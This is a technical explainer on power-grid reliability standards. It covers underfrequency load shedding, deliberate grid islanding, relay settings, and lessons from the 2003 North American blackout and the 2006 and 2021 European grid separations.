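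NERC and its regional bodies check compliance through audits, spot checks, investigations and complaints, and organisations can also certify their own compliance or report their own violations. Planners and utilities must keep most of their evidence since the last audit, and planners must keep event reviews for six calendar years. Auditors work from a common manual. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees compliance in parts of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, announced a new version of the audit checklist in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) and listed new audit worksheets for five standards due to take effect on 1 October 2026. NERC publishes the worksheets, so a utility can see in advance what an auditor will look for.

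The $1 million maximum daily fine matters only where a duty is specific enough for someone to prove a breach. The duty behind the two British companies' £1.5 million payment was specific enough, because proving that they reconnected customers too early requires only comparing two times.

### Regional versions

Some regions add their own requirements to the continental standard. The northeastern standard, which sets fixed blocks of load to shed, applies to generator owners as well as planners and utilities, as FERC's *Regional Reliability Standard PRC-006-NPCC-1* (2012) explained. It can therefore limit the frequency at which a generator disconnects, whereas PRC-006-5 only requires planners to include early trips in their simulations. FERC had asked whether owners of early-tripping generators should have to pay for extra load shedding to compensate. Several industry groups objected, and one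 called the idea technically impossible. The northeastern standard nonetheless requires matching load shedding for some older units.

The standard from SERC, the southeastern reliability body, is mainly about consistency and data. FERC's *Regional Reliability Standard PRC-006-SERC-01* (2012) approved it after changing one risk factor. SERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding Requirements* requires generator owners to file data and planners to send utilities' load-shedding data to SERC.

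In the West, planners must adopt one coordinated scheme for the whole interconnection and assess it together, without the options that R5 gives planners elsewhere. Québec's planners found no part of their grid that could survive as an island when generation is short, so they instead simulate specified extreme events, such as the loss of an entire power station or of every line along one route. Frequency there is allowed to settle as low as 59.0 Hz. According to the drafters, a limit of 59.3 Hz would have frequently disconnected customers without improving reliability.

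### The European schedule

The annex to the European Commission's emergency regulation (2017) prescribes a load-shedding schedule for each synchronous area, meaning a grid whose generators all turn in step. The schedule sets a starting frequency, a final frequency and the share of load to disconnect at each.

| | Continental Europe | Nordic | Great Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency | 49.0 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
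| Load disconnected at start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Final frequency | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Cumulative load disconnected | 45% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Permitted deviation (percentage points) | ±7 | ±10 | ±10 | ±7 |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest single step | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |

Between the two frequencies, the target rises in a straight line as frequency falls. A Continental operator could shed 5 percent at 49.0 Hz and another 8 percent at each 0.2 Hz below that, reaching 45 percent at 48.0 Hz. At 48.6 Hz the target is 21 percent, and anything from 14 to 28 percent complies. The European Commission published the British figures in the same annex, and they remain in the version Britain kept when it left the EU.

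The percentages refer to net demand, and a step that disconnects no net demand doesn't count, so a utility can't make up a step from feeders that are exporting power. Network companies must also avoid disconnecting generators where they can, especially those that provide inertia, and must avoid adding any deliberate delay to the time the relay and breaker need. The rule against delay favours speed over protection against false trips.

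Operators may shed load based on how fast frequency is falling only if it is falling faster than it would after the largest loss the grid plans for. The rate-based scheme must stop acting once frequency reaches the level at which ordinary load shedding starts, and the operator must send its regulator a detailed justification within 30 days of introducing the scheme.

Compliance checks are looser in the EU than in North America. Local network companies have 12 months to carry out the measures the grid operator assigns them, and must confirm to the operator that they have done so. The European Commission also requires relay tests, but each country decides how often they take place. The regulation has no counterpart to NERC's compliance measures and violation severity levels.

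### A performance test or a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule is easy to check because an inspector needs only the relay settings and the load on each feeder, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. But a scheme can still comply after the grid around it has changed. The four-block scheme in the worked example is close to the northeastern schedule, and a settings check would give the same result whether H was 4 seconds, 2 seconds or 1 second.

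The simulation test would distinguish those grids. With a 25 percent deficit and the same 0.2-second delay, the lowest frequency drops below the 58.0 Hz floor once the inertia constant H falls to about 1.2 seconds. At H = 1 second it reaches 57.7 Hz, low enough for some generators to trip. Fast-acting batteries could prevent this, and a planner could include them in the simulation. A performance standard therefore keeps working as the grid loses inertia, if planners repeat the simulation often enough and use realistic models. An auditor can easily check that a simulation exists and includes the seven required items, but can't easily tell whether its assumptions are right.

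PRC-006-5 requires the planner to pass a performance test and the utility to follow the resulting schedule. For a rule that many companies must follow, this division seems better than either requirement alone, since a small utility with a few dozen feeders has no practical way to simulate an interconnection. The Northeast's regional standard also sets block sizes.

### What the test does not cover

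The most obvious gap is a deficit above 25 percent. If the example area loses 35 percent of its supply with H = 4, all four blocks open and the area is still 7 percent short. Frequency crosses the 58.0 Hz floor 1.8 seconds after the loss and keeps falling. Planners don't have to simulate that case, even for an area that imports 40 percent of its power. The limit keeps the requirement manageable, because covering larger deficits means putting relays on more feeders, including some that serve essential sites. Planners may design for more, and the European percentages for Continental Europe, Great Britain and Ireland imply a much larger margin.

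The size limits for generators leave another gap, since rooftop panels are far below 20 MVA. Planners can include small generators in the simulation, but PRC-006-5 doesn't require it. In comments on FERC's 2011 proposal, the utilities' trade association backed the drafters' estimate that the standard covered about 95 percent of utility-owned capacity, and others argued that the remainder was too small to matter. In Britain in 2019, however, unnecessary trips of many small generators made the shortfall worse.

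The standard also doesn't list customers to exempt from load shedding, or prohibit counting the same feeders towards both automatic and manual shedding. FERC warned in 2011 that this double counting could leave operators trying to shed load that had already been disconnected automatically. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the relays will work when needed. Separate maintenance rules cover that.

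Real events are the best check on a simulation, but R11 applies only if an island forms. The British event of 2019 would not have triggered it, because the grid did not split into islands. Some industry groups defended this limit. The grid operator for much of the Midwest argued that a scheme can be truly judged only after an island has formed, and that other reviews would be costly. FERC saw value in reviewing events without islands, but accepted NERC's assurance that it would examine them under its general rules or its event analysis program. That program was still being developed and was not part of the mandatory rules.

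## Splitting a grid into islands on purpose

Under PRC-006-5, planners list the islands they expect and design load shedding for each one, but the standard doesn't control where the grid breaks. In most large disturbances, relays open whichever lines come under the most strain, forming accidental islands, which engineers call uncontrolled separation. In a controlled separation, relays open lines that engineers chose in advance, so that each part keeps a workable balance of generation and load. Operators treat this as a last resort, when generators in two parts of the grid can no longer turn in step.

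### How parts of a grid fall out of step

Alternating current flows along a line when the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. Engineers measure the lead as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. The power that flows is roughly

P = (V² / X) × sin δ

where V is the voltage, X the impedance of the path and δ the angle. The flow is greatest at 90 degrees. Below that, a larger angle carries more power, which slows the generators at the sending end, speeds up those at the receiving end and so pulls the two groups back together. Above 90 degrees, a larger angle carries less power. The sending generators can't export all their output, so they speed up and the angle keeps growing. The two groups have then lost synchronism.

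Losing a line raises X, which can use up the margin at once. Suppose two identical lines connect two regions at an angle of 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5. If one line trips, X doubles, and carrying the same power requires a sine of 1, or an angle of 90 degrees.

Once the two groups lose synchronism, the faster one repeatedly overtakes the slower one. Each time their voltage waves are opposed, the voltage near the middle of the path drops to almost zero and the current becomes very large. The voltage recovers as the waves realign. If the two groups differ by 0.5 Hz, this happens every two seconds, and each time it puts heavy mechanical stress on the generators.

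Distance relays, the most common relays on high-voltage lines, divide voltage by current and trip when the result is small, because a nearby short circuit produces low voltage and high current. The beat between two parts of a grid running at different frequencies also produces low voltage and high current, so without other arrangements the grid splits wherever the voltage happens to be lowest.

### Relays that block and relays that trip

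Power-swing blocking stops a distance relay from tripping during a swing. A short circuit changes the measured impedance almost instantly, while a swing changes it gradually, so the relay can distinguish them by timing the change. The block has to lift if a fault occurs during the swing. Most faults affect the three phases of a line unequally, so the relay unblocks when it measures an unbalanced current.

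Out-of-step relays do the opposite, opening a line once the two sides have clearly lost synchronism. Engineers install them only on the lines where they want the grid to split. France and Spain have them at both ends of their cross-border lines. *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes how these relays detect a beat by looking for at least ten falling voltage peaks in a row followed by four rising ones. On the main cross-border lines, a beat counts only if voltage falls below 65 percent of its previous peak, and the relay opens the line after two such beats. On local 63-kilovolt lines, one beat below 80 percent is enough. Waiting for a second beat makes the relay less likely to split a grid that could have recovered, but it leaves the grid under stress for a second or more longer.

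### Choosing where to cut

The boundary should run between groups of generators that swing together. If an island contains machines from two weakly linked groups, it may lose synchronism internally and split again. Slow coherency is the usual method for finding these groups.

Slow coherency means calculating a grid's slowest swings and grouping the generators that move by similar amounts in them. For small movements, generators behave like masses joined by springs, and the stiffness of each spring is the extra power that flows for each extra degree of angle between the two generators. Take four identical generators in a row, A, B, C and D, with a stiffness of 10 between A and B and between C and D, but only 1 between B and C. This system can swing in three ways. In the slowest, the four move by 1, 0.90, −0.90 and −1, so A and B swing together against C and D. In the other two, A swings against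 B and C against D, more than four times as fast. The boundary therefore belongs between B and C.

Which machines oscillate together depends mainly on the network and only weakly on where a disturbance starts, so engineers can choose boundaries in advance. The French grid operator, RTE, has 19 zones based on these groups of machines. According to ENTSO-E, it has out-of-step relays at both ends of the 400 and 225 kilovolt lines between zones.

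Substations between two coherent groups of generators can usually go to either side, so the planner picks the cut that leaves the smallest imbalance. That is the cut with the least net flow just before the split, because the importing side loses that power.

Suppose an island with 10 GW of load could keep either 8 GW or 6 GW of generation, depending on where the grid is cut. The table applies the earlier four-block scheme, with H = 4 seconds.

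| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation inside | 8 GW | 6 GW |
| Imbalance | 20% | 40% |
| Initial fall in frequency | 1.5 Hz per second | 3.0 Hz per second |
| Load shed | 2.1 GW (three blocks) | 2.8 GW (four blocks) |
| Balance afterwards | 0.1 GW surplus | 1.2 GW short |
| Lowest frequency | 58.99 Hz | Below 58.0 Hz after 1.1 seconds and still falling |

The scheme stops the fall in frequency after cut A, which is within the 25 percent design disturbance. Cut B exceeds that limit, so the island probably blacks out even if every planner and utility has complied with PRC-006-5. The table also makes cut B look less severe than it is, because an island with fewer generators running would probably have less inertia.

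### The island with too much generation

A cut that leaves one island short of power leaves the rest of the grid with an equal surplus. If the rest of the grid in this example has 20 GW of load, cut A leaves it with 22 GW of generation and cut B with 24 GW. With the same inertia constant and no response from governors, its frequency would pass the 61.8 Hz ceiling after 2.4 seconds under cut A and 1.2 seconds under cut B.

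In an island with surplus generation, load shedding would make the imbalance worse. Governors have to reduce output quickly, and if they can't, some generators must disconnect. Operators can also send more power to other grids through direct-current links. If many generators trip at the same frequency, the surplus can turn into a shortage, so the order in which they disconnect matters. The simulation test in PRC-006-5 covers only under-frequency conditions, so a planner could pass it without studying the island with the surplus.

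### Remedial action schemes

Out-of-step relays act after synchronism is lost. A remedial action scheme, also called a special protection scheme, can act earlier, when it detects a combination of conditions that planners have identified as dangerous. For example, if two particular lines open while flow is above a set limit, the scheme might trip a power station, disconnect load or open a group of lines. These schemes often collect signals from several substations.

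Such schemes disconnect healthy equipment, so a false operation can start a disturbance. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of standard PRC-012-2, aims to ensure that they don't introduce unintentional or unacceptable risks. Owners must submit a scheme's details for review before putting it into service, changing how it functions or retiring it. The reviewer is the reliability coordinator, which supervises the region's grid in real time. At least every five years, the planning coordinator must check whether the scheme still serves its purpose, whether it interferes with others and what would happen if one component malfunctioned. Owners must analyse each operation or failure to operate, normally within 120 days, and test most schemes every six years.

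These duties became enforceable slowly. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC treated the original standards on reviewing schemes as "fill in the blank" texts, like the first load-shedding standard, and objected that they assigned duties to the wrong regional bodies. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the replacement, which created one review programme for the whole continent. The new standard took effect at the start of 2021, after the 36 months allowed by NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2*.

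NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes relays that only detect loss of synchronism, so the standard would not cover a North American boundary that used only such relays.

### Three European separations

Europe's connected grid has split several times this century. ENTSO-E (2023) lists Italy in 2003, the three-way split of 2006, Turkey in 2015 and two separations in 2021. The table compares the 2006 event with the two from 2021.

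| | 4 November 2006 | 8 January 2021 | 24 July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Three | Two | Two |
| Boundary | Through Germany and Austria, then between Croatia and Hungary | From the Romania–Ukraine border to the Adriatic coast in Dalmatia | Near the France–Spain border |
| What opened the lines | Overload and distance relays | Mainly distance relays | Mainly out-of-step relays |
| Imports lost | 8,940 MW (western area) | 5,800 MW (north-western area) | About 2,500 MW (Iberia) |
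| Lowest frequency | About 49 Hz | 49.74 Hz | 48.68 Hz |
| Load shed, excluding pumps | About 17,000 MW | About 1,700 MW | 4,872 MW |
| Time until resynchronised | 38 minutes | 63 minutes | 33 minutes |

The 2006 separation began with a planned outage, when the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. This pushed more power onto another line, which was set to trip at 3,000 amperes at E.ON's end and 2,100 at the neighbouring operator's end. UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental grid operators, wrote in its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* that E.ON's staff did not take the lower setting into account. At 22:10 they connected two busbars (the conductors that join lines in a substation), expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The current instead rose by 67 amperes and the line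 tripped. About 16 seconds later, Europe's grid had split into three parts.

The western area lost imports equal to slightly less than 5 percent of its load, but it shed nearly twice that much load because about 10,900 MW of its own generation also tripped. Many wind farms and small heat-and-power plants did not have to stay connected below 49.5 Hz. More than 15 million households lost power.

The north-eastern area instead had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, about 17 percent of its generation, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 Hz. Wind farms tripped, which helped, but they then reconnected automatically while operators were trying to reduce output, and frequency started climbing again. The extra wind power flowed east and loaded one Czech line to 140 percent of its limit. UCTE described a real danger of a further split. The south-eastern area was only about 770 MW short and shed no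 load.

Operators then tried to reconnect areas whose frequencies still differed. The first seven attempts to reconnect the western and north-eastern areas failed, some at a frequency difference of about 0.3 Hz, and a reconnected line tripped again within seconds. The eighth attempt succeeded at a difference of about 0.18 Hz.

The January 2021 separation started when overload protection disconnected two busbars from each other at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia. The operator's computer model had treated the two busbars as one, so its automatic security checks could not include that failure. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) found that the next line to trip, in Serbia, set off angular instability. Distance relays then cut the grid in two within 20 seconds, again along a boundary nobody had chosen.

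Its consequences were much milder. Frequency in the north-west never came near 49 Hz, the level at which ordinary customers start to lose power. French and Italian schemes disconnected industrial customers that had agreed to this by contract, and direct-current links brought in up to 535 MW from the Nordic grid. On the side with surplus power, a special protection scheme in Turkey disconnected 975 MW of generation, which prevented a local blackout and helped limit the rise in frequency.

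In July 2021 the grid did split along a planned boundary. A wildfire in southern France short-circuited two parallel 400-kilovolt lines, about two minutes apart. After the first tripped, the French and Spanish operators agreed to cut the flow into Spain from 2,500 to 1,200 MW. Before the cut took effect, an overload relay disconnected a third line, and Iberia lost synchronism. ENTSO-E recorded beats of 71, 64 and 60 percent at the French end of the largest remaining line. The first was too shallow for the relay there to count, so it tripped after the third. The separation took about four seconds.

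Two of the last three lines to France opened as planned. The third opened slightly earlier, when a distance relay detected a swing but unblocked because of unbalanced current. Some French substations also stayed connected to Spain, so the actual boundary differed a little from the border. After the split, relays shed 4,872 MW of load and 2,302 MW of pumps that were storing water for hydroelectric plants. The expert panel's conclusions, which ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) summarises, were that the defence plans worked properly. (ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives the separation as "about an hour", though the operators' log shows 33 minutes.)

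The July 2021 split is good evidence that out-of-step relays can split a grid quickly in the right place, but weak evidence that planned boundaries keep customers supplied. Iberia shed nearly three times the power it had been importing, if pumps are counted, while the western area in 2006 shed about twice its lost imports. The Pyrenees are also a natural weak point with few lines across them, so the grid might well have split there anyway. The loss of generators after the split affected the result more than the choice of boundary did.

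### What a split costs

An island loses access to the inertia and reserves of its neighbours. In 2006 the automatic primary reserve was about 2,050 MW in the western area and 700 MW in the north-eastern one, a small fraction of the imbalance in each. In 2021 Spain and Portugal together had to provide 430 MW of primary reserve. Inertia matters just as much, because frequency changes faster when there is less of it. In January 2021 the same 5,800 MW imbalance changed frequency by 0.06 Hz per second in the large north-western area and 0.3 Hz per second in the much smaller south-eastern one. Reconnecting islands is also risky, because any remaining difference in frequency causes a power swing. When Iberia reconnected with a difference of 0.218 Hz, the flow on the line oscillated by 1,840 MW for about half a minute.

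A split at the wrong moment can cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. After the second French line tripped in July 2021, voltage was low and the angle across the border was close to its limit, but the system stayed stable for 73 seconds. Splitting the grid at the border then would have removed 2,500 MW from Iberia while operators were already reducing the flow. The third line tripped before they finished, so an early split would have done little extra harm, but nobody could have known that at the time. A scheme with a more sensitive trigger will sometimes split a grid that would have recovered, while a slower scheme exposes generators to more beats and leaves more time for distance relays to trip lines elsewhere.

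Boundaries also go out of date as generation moves. If a 2 GW power station inside cut A closes and wind farms outside replace it, the same cut leaves 6 GW of generation for 10 GW of load, as cut B did. Flows can also shift within days. In January 2021 the Balkans were exporting heavily because the weather there was warm and Orthodox Christmas had reduced demand, while western Europe was cold. The expert panel recommended that operators check whether their defence plans, including special protection schemes, are coordinated and geographically balanced. A review every five years can catch the closure of a power station but not a shift in flows within days. An adaptive scheme could recalculate the cut from live measurements, but it would have the same drawbacks as adaptive load shedding.

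### Islands that run mostly on inverters

ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projected a steady decline in inertia between 2025 and 2040. This affects islands more than the connected grid, since an island may be left with very few spinning machines. Most inverters today synchronise to the voltage wave they measure, which can shift abruptly in an island with few machines. Grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency, can help hold an island together if they have spare power or storage behind them. Planners would also need to revise slow coherency, because it bases its groups on the inertia of rotating machines, while an inverter's response depends largely on its control software.

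In July 2021, load shedding in Spain contributed to the loss of some of the generation it was meant to support. Spain lost about 2,670 MW, nearly all of it from distributed plants such as wind, solar and small heat-and-power units. The largest identified cause was over-voltage, which accounted for 1,074 MW. Voltage in northern Spain had risen to 451 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, partly because of the load shedding and partly because operators had switched off voltage-lowering reactors minutes earlier, when voltage was too low.

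ENTSO-E's system-protection experts concluded from the event that every unit must withstand voltage deviations and rapid frequency changes within a defined range. The expert panel had already found that some owners of distributed generation were not meeting binding requirements, and it asked regulators and network companies to monitor compliance. Iberia separated again on 28 April 2025, and ENTSO-E (2026) found that load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse because over-voltage had caused it.

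## Setting protective relays so that they do not spread a failure

Distance relays opened most of the lines along which Europe split in January 2021, and protection at many small power plants deepened Spain's shortage that July. A relay can spread a failure while working as its owner set it. Sensitive thresholds and short delays help protect a line or generator, but keeping the grid whole requires less sensitive settings and longer delays. In North America, owners largely decided how to balance these aims until 2010, when FERC approved the first enforceable limit on how easily a line relay may trip under heavy load.

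### The nearest relay acts first

Suppose one line runs from substation A to substation B and another from B to C, and lightning short-circuits the line from B to C. The relays at the two ends of that line should open it within about a tenth of a second, and every other line should stay in service. Part of the fault current flows through A, so the relay there also measures high current, but it has to delay tripping. Engineers call this selectivity.

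The relay at A must also respond to the fault, because the equipment at B might fail. If B's breaker sticks, a breaker at A has to cut off the current, even though this may also cut off customers at B. A's delay must therefore be long enough for B's relay to trip, for B's breaker to interrupt the current and for A's relay to reset, plus a margin. Designers commonly allow 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A longer delay makes a needless trip less likely, but it also lets the fault last longer if B fails. Nearby generators speed up during the fault and may lose synchronism.

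A relay can fail to trip during a fault, or it can trip when its own line is healthy. Dependability is resistance to the first error, and security is resistance to the second. Adding relays usually improves one and worsens the other. The table assumes that each relay makes each error 1 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
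| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Owners of high-voltage lines usually install two sets of relays, either of which can trip the line. This is sensible when the grid meets the N-1 criterion, because the grid can then survive the needless loss of one line, whereas an uncleared fault can destroy equipment and pull generators out of step. This reasoning weakens once several lines are out and the grid can't spare another. Also, if a company sets all its relays by the same method, they may all trip for the same wrong reason.

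### Measuring distance with voltage and current

A distance relay measures the voltage and current on a line and divides the voltage by the current. During a short circuit, the result is the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, which shows how far away the fault is. High-voltage lines have an impedance of roughly 0.6 ohms per mile, so a fault 40 miles away gives about 24 ohms. A stronger power station behind the relay would raise the voltage and the current in the same proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged.

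Each relay has several zones, described in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's account of the 2003 blackout. The table applies them to the relay at A, assuming a 50-mile line from A to B (30 ohms) and a 30-mile line from B to C (18 ohms).

| Zone | Covers | Reach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line from A to B | 24 ohms | None |
| 2 | All of that line and slightly beyond | 36 ohms | Typically 0.3 to 0.5 s |
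| 3 | Both lines, with a 20% margin | 58 ohms | 1 to 2 s |

Zone 1 stops short of B because small measurement errors could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault just past B. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line, and its delay gives B's relays time to clear faults beyond B. Zone 3 provides remote backup.

Ordinary load also produces a ratio of voltage to current. On a 345-kilovolt line, the voltage between each conductor and earth is 199 kilovolts, so a current of 3,000 amperes gives a ratio of 66 ohms, which is outside all three zones. The ratio falls as current rises and voltage drops. At 4,500 amperes and 85 percent of normal voltage, it is 37.6 ohms, less than the reach of zone 3.

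The relay can still tell load from a fault by the angle between voltage and current. Current lags voltage by about 85 degrees in a short circuit on a high-voltage line, and by less than 30 degrees under ordinary load. On a graph of impedance, a typical zone is a circle that reaches farthest at the fault angle. Its reach at any other angle is the maximum reach multiplied by the cosine of the difference between the two angles. The 58-ohm zone therefore reaches only 33 ohms at 30 degrees, and the overload above stays just outside it. If the current lagged by 45 degrees, the zone would reach 44 ohms and the same overload would trip the line.

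Engineers often need a much longer zone 3 because other sources feed the same fault. Suppose a power station at B supplies twice as much current to a fault at C as A does. The current from B to C is then three times A's current, and the relay at A measures 30 + 3 × 18 = 84 ohms instead of 48. Zone 3 must reach 84 ohms to detect that fault, and it would then reach 48 ohms at the load angle.

### The Sammis-Star line, 14 August 2003

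The Sammis-Star line in northeast Ohio had such a long backup zone. According to NERC's technical report of July 2004, reproduced in EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, engineers had set the relay at the Sammis power station to detect faults on the far side of a transformer at Star, in case a breaker there failed. Transformers have a high impedance, so the zone had to reach well past the end of the line.

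The Sammis-Star line became overloaded at 15:42, when the third 345-kilovolt line in the area locked out after touching a tree. Sixteen 138-kilovolt lines failed one after another that afternoon. One of them, from Dale to West Canton, ran at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes until it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Its load moved back to the 345-kilovolt network, and Sammis-Star tripped two seconds later.

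The line had no short circuit. The Task Force put its load above 120 percent of its rating and the voltage at Star at 90.8 percent of normal. According to the NERC report, fault recorders showed 2,850 amperes just before the trip, or 130 percent of the emergency rating. That current corresponds to an impedance of about 70 ohms at normal voltage and 63 ohms at Star's reduced voltage. The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day, which increased the impedance angle and moved the measurement towards the part of the circle with the longest reach. The load fell within the relay's settings for a distant fault, so the relay opened the line after its delay. Both investigations concluded that it had operated as designed.

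Other relays then did the same across Ohio and Michigan.

| Time | Line | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Zone 3, no fault |
| 16:08:59 | Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum | Short circuit to earth, then zone 3 after reclosing |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central | Zone 3, with voltage at 80% |
| 16:10:36 | Three lines in southern Michigan | Backup zones |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry-Ashtabula-Erie West | Zone 3, cutting northern Ohio off from Pennsylvania |

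Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that owners had set to act like zone 3. Some of these zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200 percent beyond their own line and had no deliberate delay. The Task Force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays the common mode of failure that accelerated the blackout's spread. It did not call them the cause, because tree contacts and operators' mistakes had already weakened the grid.

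The Task Force also estimated that, if these relays had not tripped, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something, and the system would probably have remained stable in the meantime. That could have left between 15 minutes and an hour for operators to act or for automatic load shedding to work. The estimate is plausible, but the extra time would have helped only if someone had used it, and operators in Ohio had already let an hour pass.

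### The rule that answered it

NERC's investigation, published as *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, concluded that companies had not consistently used available protection technology to slow or stop a cascade. In February 2004, NERC told transmission owners to review zone 3 settings on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The Task Force wanted the review to include important 115- and 138-kilovolt lines, and zone 2 relays that behaved like zone 3 relays. FERC approved the resulting standard, PRC-023, on 18 March 2010. It covers lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and lower-voltage lines that planners select.

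The main requirement, R1, is that relays must detect all faults without limiting how much power a line can carry. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2023) gives thirteen criteria, and an owner may use any one of them for a particular circuit. Under the basic criterion, a relay must not operate at or below 150 percent of the line's rating. The owner must check this at 0.85 of nominal voltage, with current lagging by 30 degrees.

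For a 345-kilovolt line rated at 3,000 amperes, the test current is 4,500 amperes. The lowest impedance that the relay must treat as load is

Z = 0.85 × 345,000 / (√3 × 1.5 × 3,000) = 37.6 ohms

The relay's reach at 30 degrees must therefore be less than 37.6 ohms. A circular zone with its longest reach at 85 degrees can extend to about 65 ohms at that angle. The table compares that limit with the two versions of zone 3 in the earlier example.

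| Longest reach | Reach at 30 degrees | Trips above, at 0.85 voltage | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 ohms | 33 ohms | 170% of rating | Yes |
| 65.6 ohms | 37.6 ohms | 150% of rating | At the limit |
| 84 ohms | 48 ohms | 117% of rating | No |

The owner of the 84-ohm relay could shorten the zone and install separate protection at B against a stuck breaker. With a digital relay, the owner could instead cut a wedge out of the circle at load angles and keep the full reach at 85 degrees. But a short circuit through a tree or dry ground has added resistance, which lowers the angle and can put a real fault inside the wedge. That is why R1 requires relays to detect all faults.

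PRC-023 tests a single operating point, and conditions in a real emergency can be worse. At 80 percent voltage, the level at which the East Lima line tripped, a relay with a circular zone set exactly at the limit trips at 141 percent of the line's rating instead of 150. At 85 percent voltage, it trips at 112 percent if the current lags by 45 degrees. Such a relay would have kept Sammis-Star in service at 2,850 amperes and 90.8 percent voltage only if the current lagged by less than about 40 degrees. The line was carrying so much reactive power that the angle may have been larger.

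The test also depends on an accurate rating. FirstEnergy, the utility operating the line, used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), while neighbouring utilities and the regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA. The recorded 2,850 amperes is 130 percent of FirstEnergy's rating but 158 percent of the lower one, so the load would have exceeded what the rule protects under the lower rating.

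A line carrying 150 percent of its rated current produces 2.25 times as much heat as at its rated current, so an overload is still unsafe under PRC-023. The standard relies on operators to shift generation or shed load, and it assumes that they can see the problem and act before the line sags.

### Power swings and coordination between owners

Some lines that tripped in 2003 were not overloaded beforehand. By 16:10:38 power was surging between regions, and a surge can resemble a fault. If two regions have equal voltage magnitudes, a relay halfway between them measures half the total impedance multiplied by the cotangent of half the angle between their voltages. The measured impedance falls as the angle widens, from 0.87 of the total at 60 degrees to 0.5 at 90 and 0.29 at 120. In a stable swing the angle widens and then narrows again, but a relay that trips at the widest point can separate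 regions that would have recovered.

According to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*, FERC told NERC to write a standard on this problem when it approved PRC-023. That standard, PRC-026, requires planners to identify each year the lines and generators at risk from swings, and owners to check their relays. The usual test is that a relay must not trip while the angle is 120 degrees or less. The test applies only to relays that act within a quarter of a second, because a stable swing normally passes through the relay's zone before a slower relay can trip.

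PRC-027 covers selectivity. When a power station opens or closes nearby, the fault current changes, and delays and reaches that worked together when engineers chose them may no longer do so. At least every six years, owners must either restudy coordination or compare fault currents with a baseline and restudy where they have changed by 15 percent or more. Where two companies own the relays at opposite ends of a line, each must send the other its proposed settings. This helps only if staff take the other company's settings into account, and E.ON Netz's staff did not in 2006.

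### Keeping generators connected

Setting a generator's relays involves the same conflict between protecting equipment and supporting the grid. PRC-024 limits how early these relays may act. Its graphs of frequency and voltage against time mark the areas in which a relay may not trip the generator. In the Eastern Interconnection, a relay must wait about 33 seconds at 58.5 Hz, the lowest frequency in the H = 2 example. When voltage is high, it may trip after one second at 110 percent of nominal and immediately at 120 percent.

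This approach suits machines whose relays are the main reason they disconnect, but an inverter's control software can also cut its output without a relay tripping. ReliabilityFirst quotes FERC's finding, in Order No. 901 of 2023, that some inverter-based plants reduce output, trip or enter "momentary cessation" when voltage or frequency varies. In momentary cessation, an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current. A grid planner who checked only the relay settings would miss this behavior.

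North America now has separate standards for the two kinds of plant. In July 2025, FERC approved a revised PRC-024 for conventional generators and older wind turbines, a new standard, PRC-029, for inverter-based plants, and a definition of ride-through (*Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through*, 2025). When it proposed approval, FERC (2025) explained that PRC-024 is meant to stop protection from tripping machines during defined frequency and voltage excursions, while PRC-029 is meant to make inverter-based plants ride through disturbances. It added that past incidents had shown the need for the standards.

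An auditor can check a PRC-024 relay at any time by comparing its setting with the curve. Compliance with PRC-029 depends on the whole plant, including its software, so the strongest evidence is a recording of how the plant behaved in a real disturbance. A requirement on the whole plant's behavior is closer to what the grid needs, but a plant may run for years before a disturbance is severe enough to test it. PRC-028 helps by requiring recording equipment, and PRC-030 by requiring owners to investigate unexpected changes in output. According to Mark Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*, NERC filed all three inverter standards in November 2024 and FERC had approved them by July 2025. Further work under the order runs through 2026.

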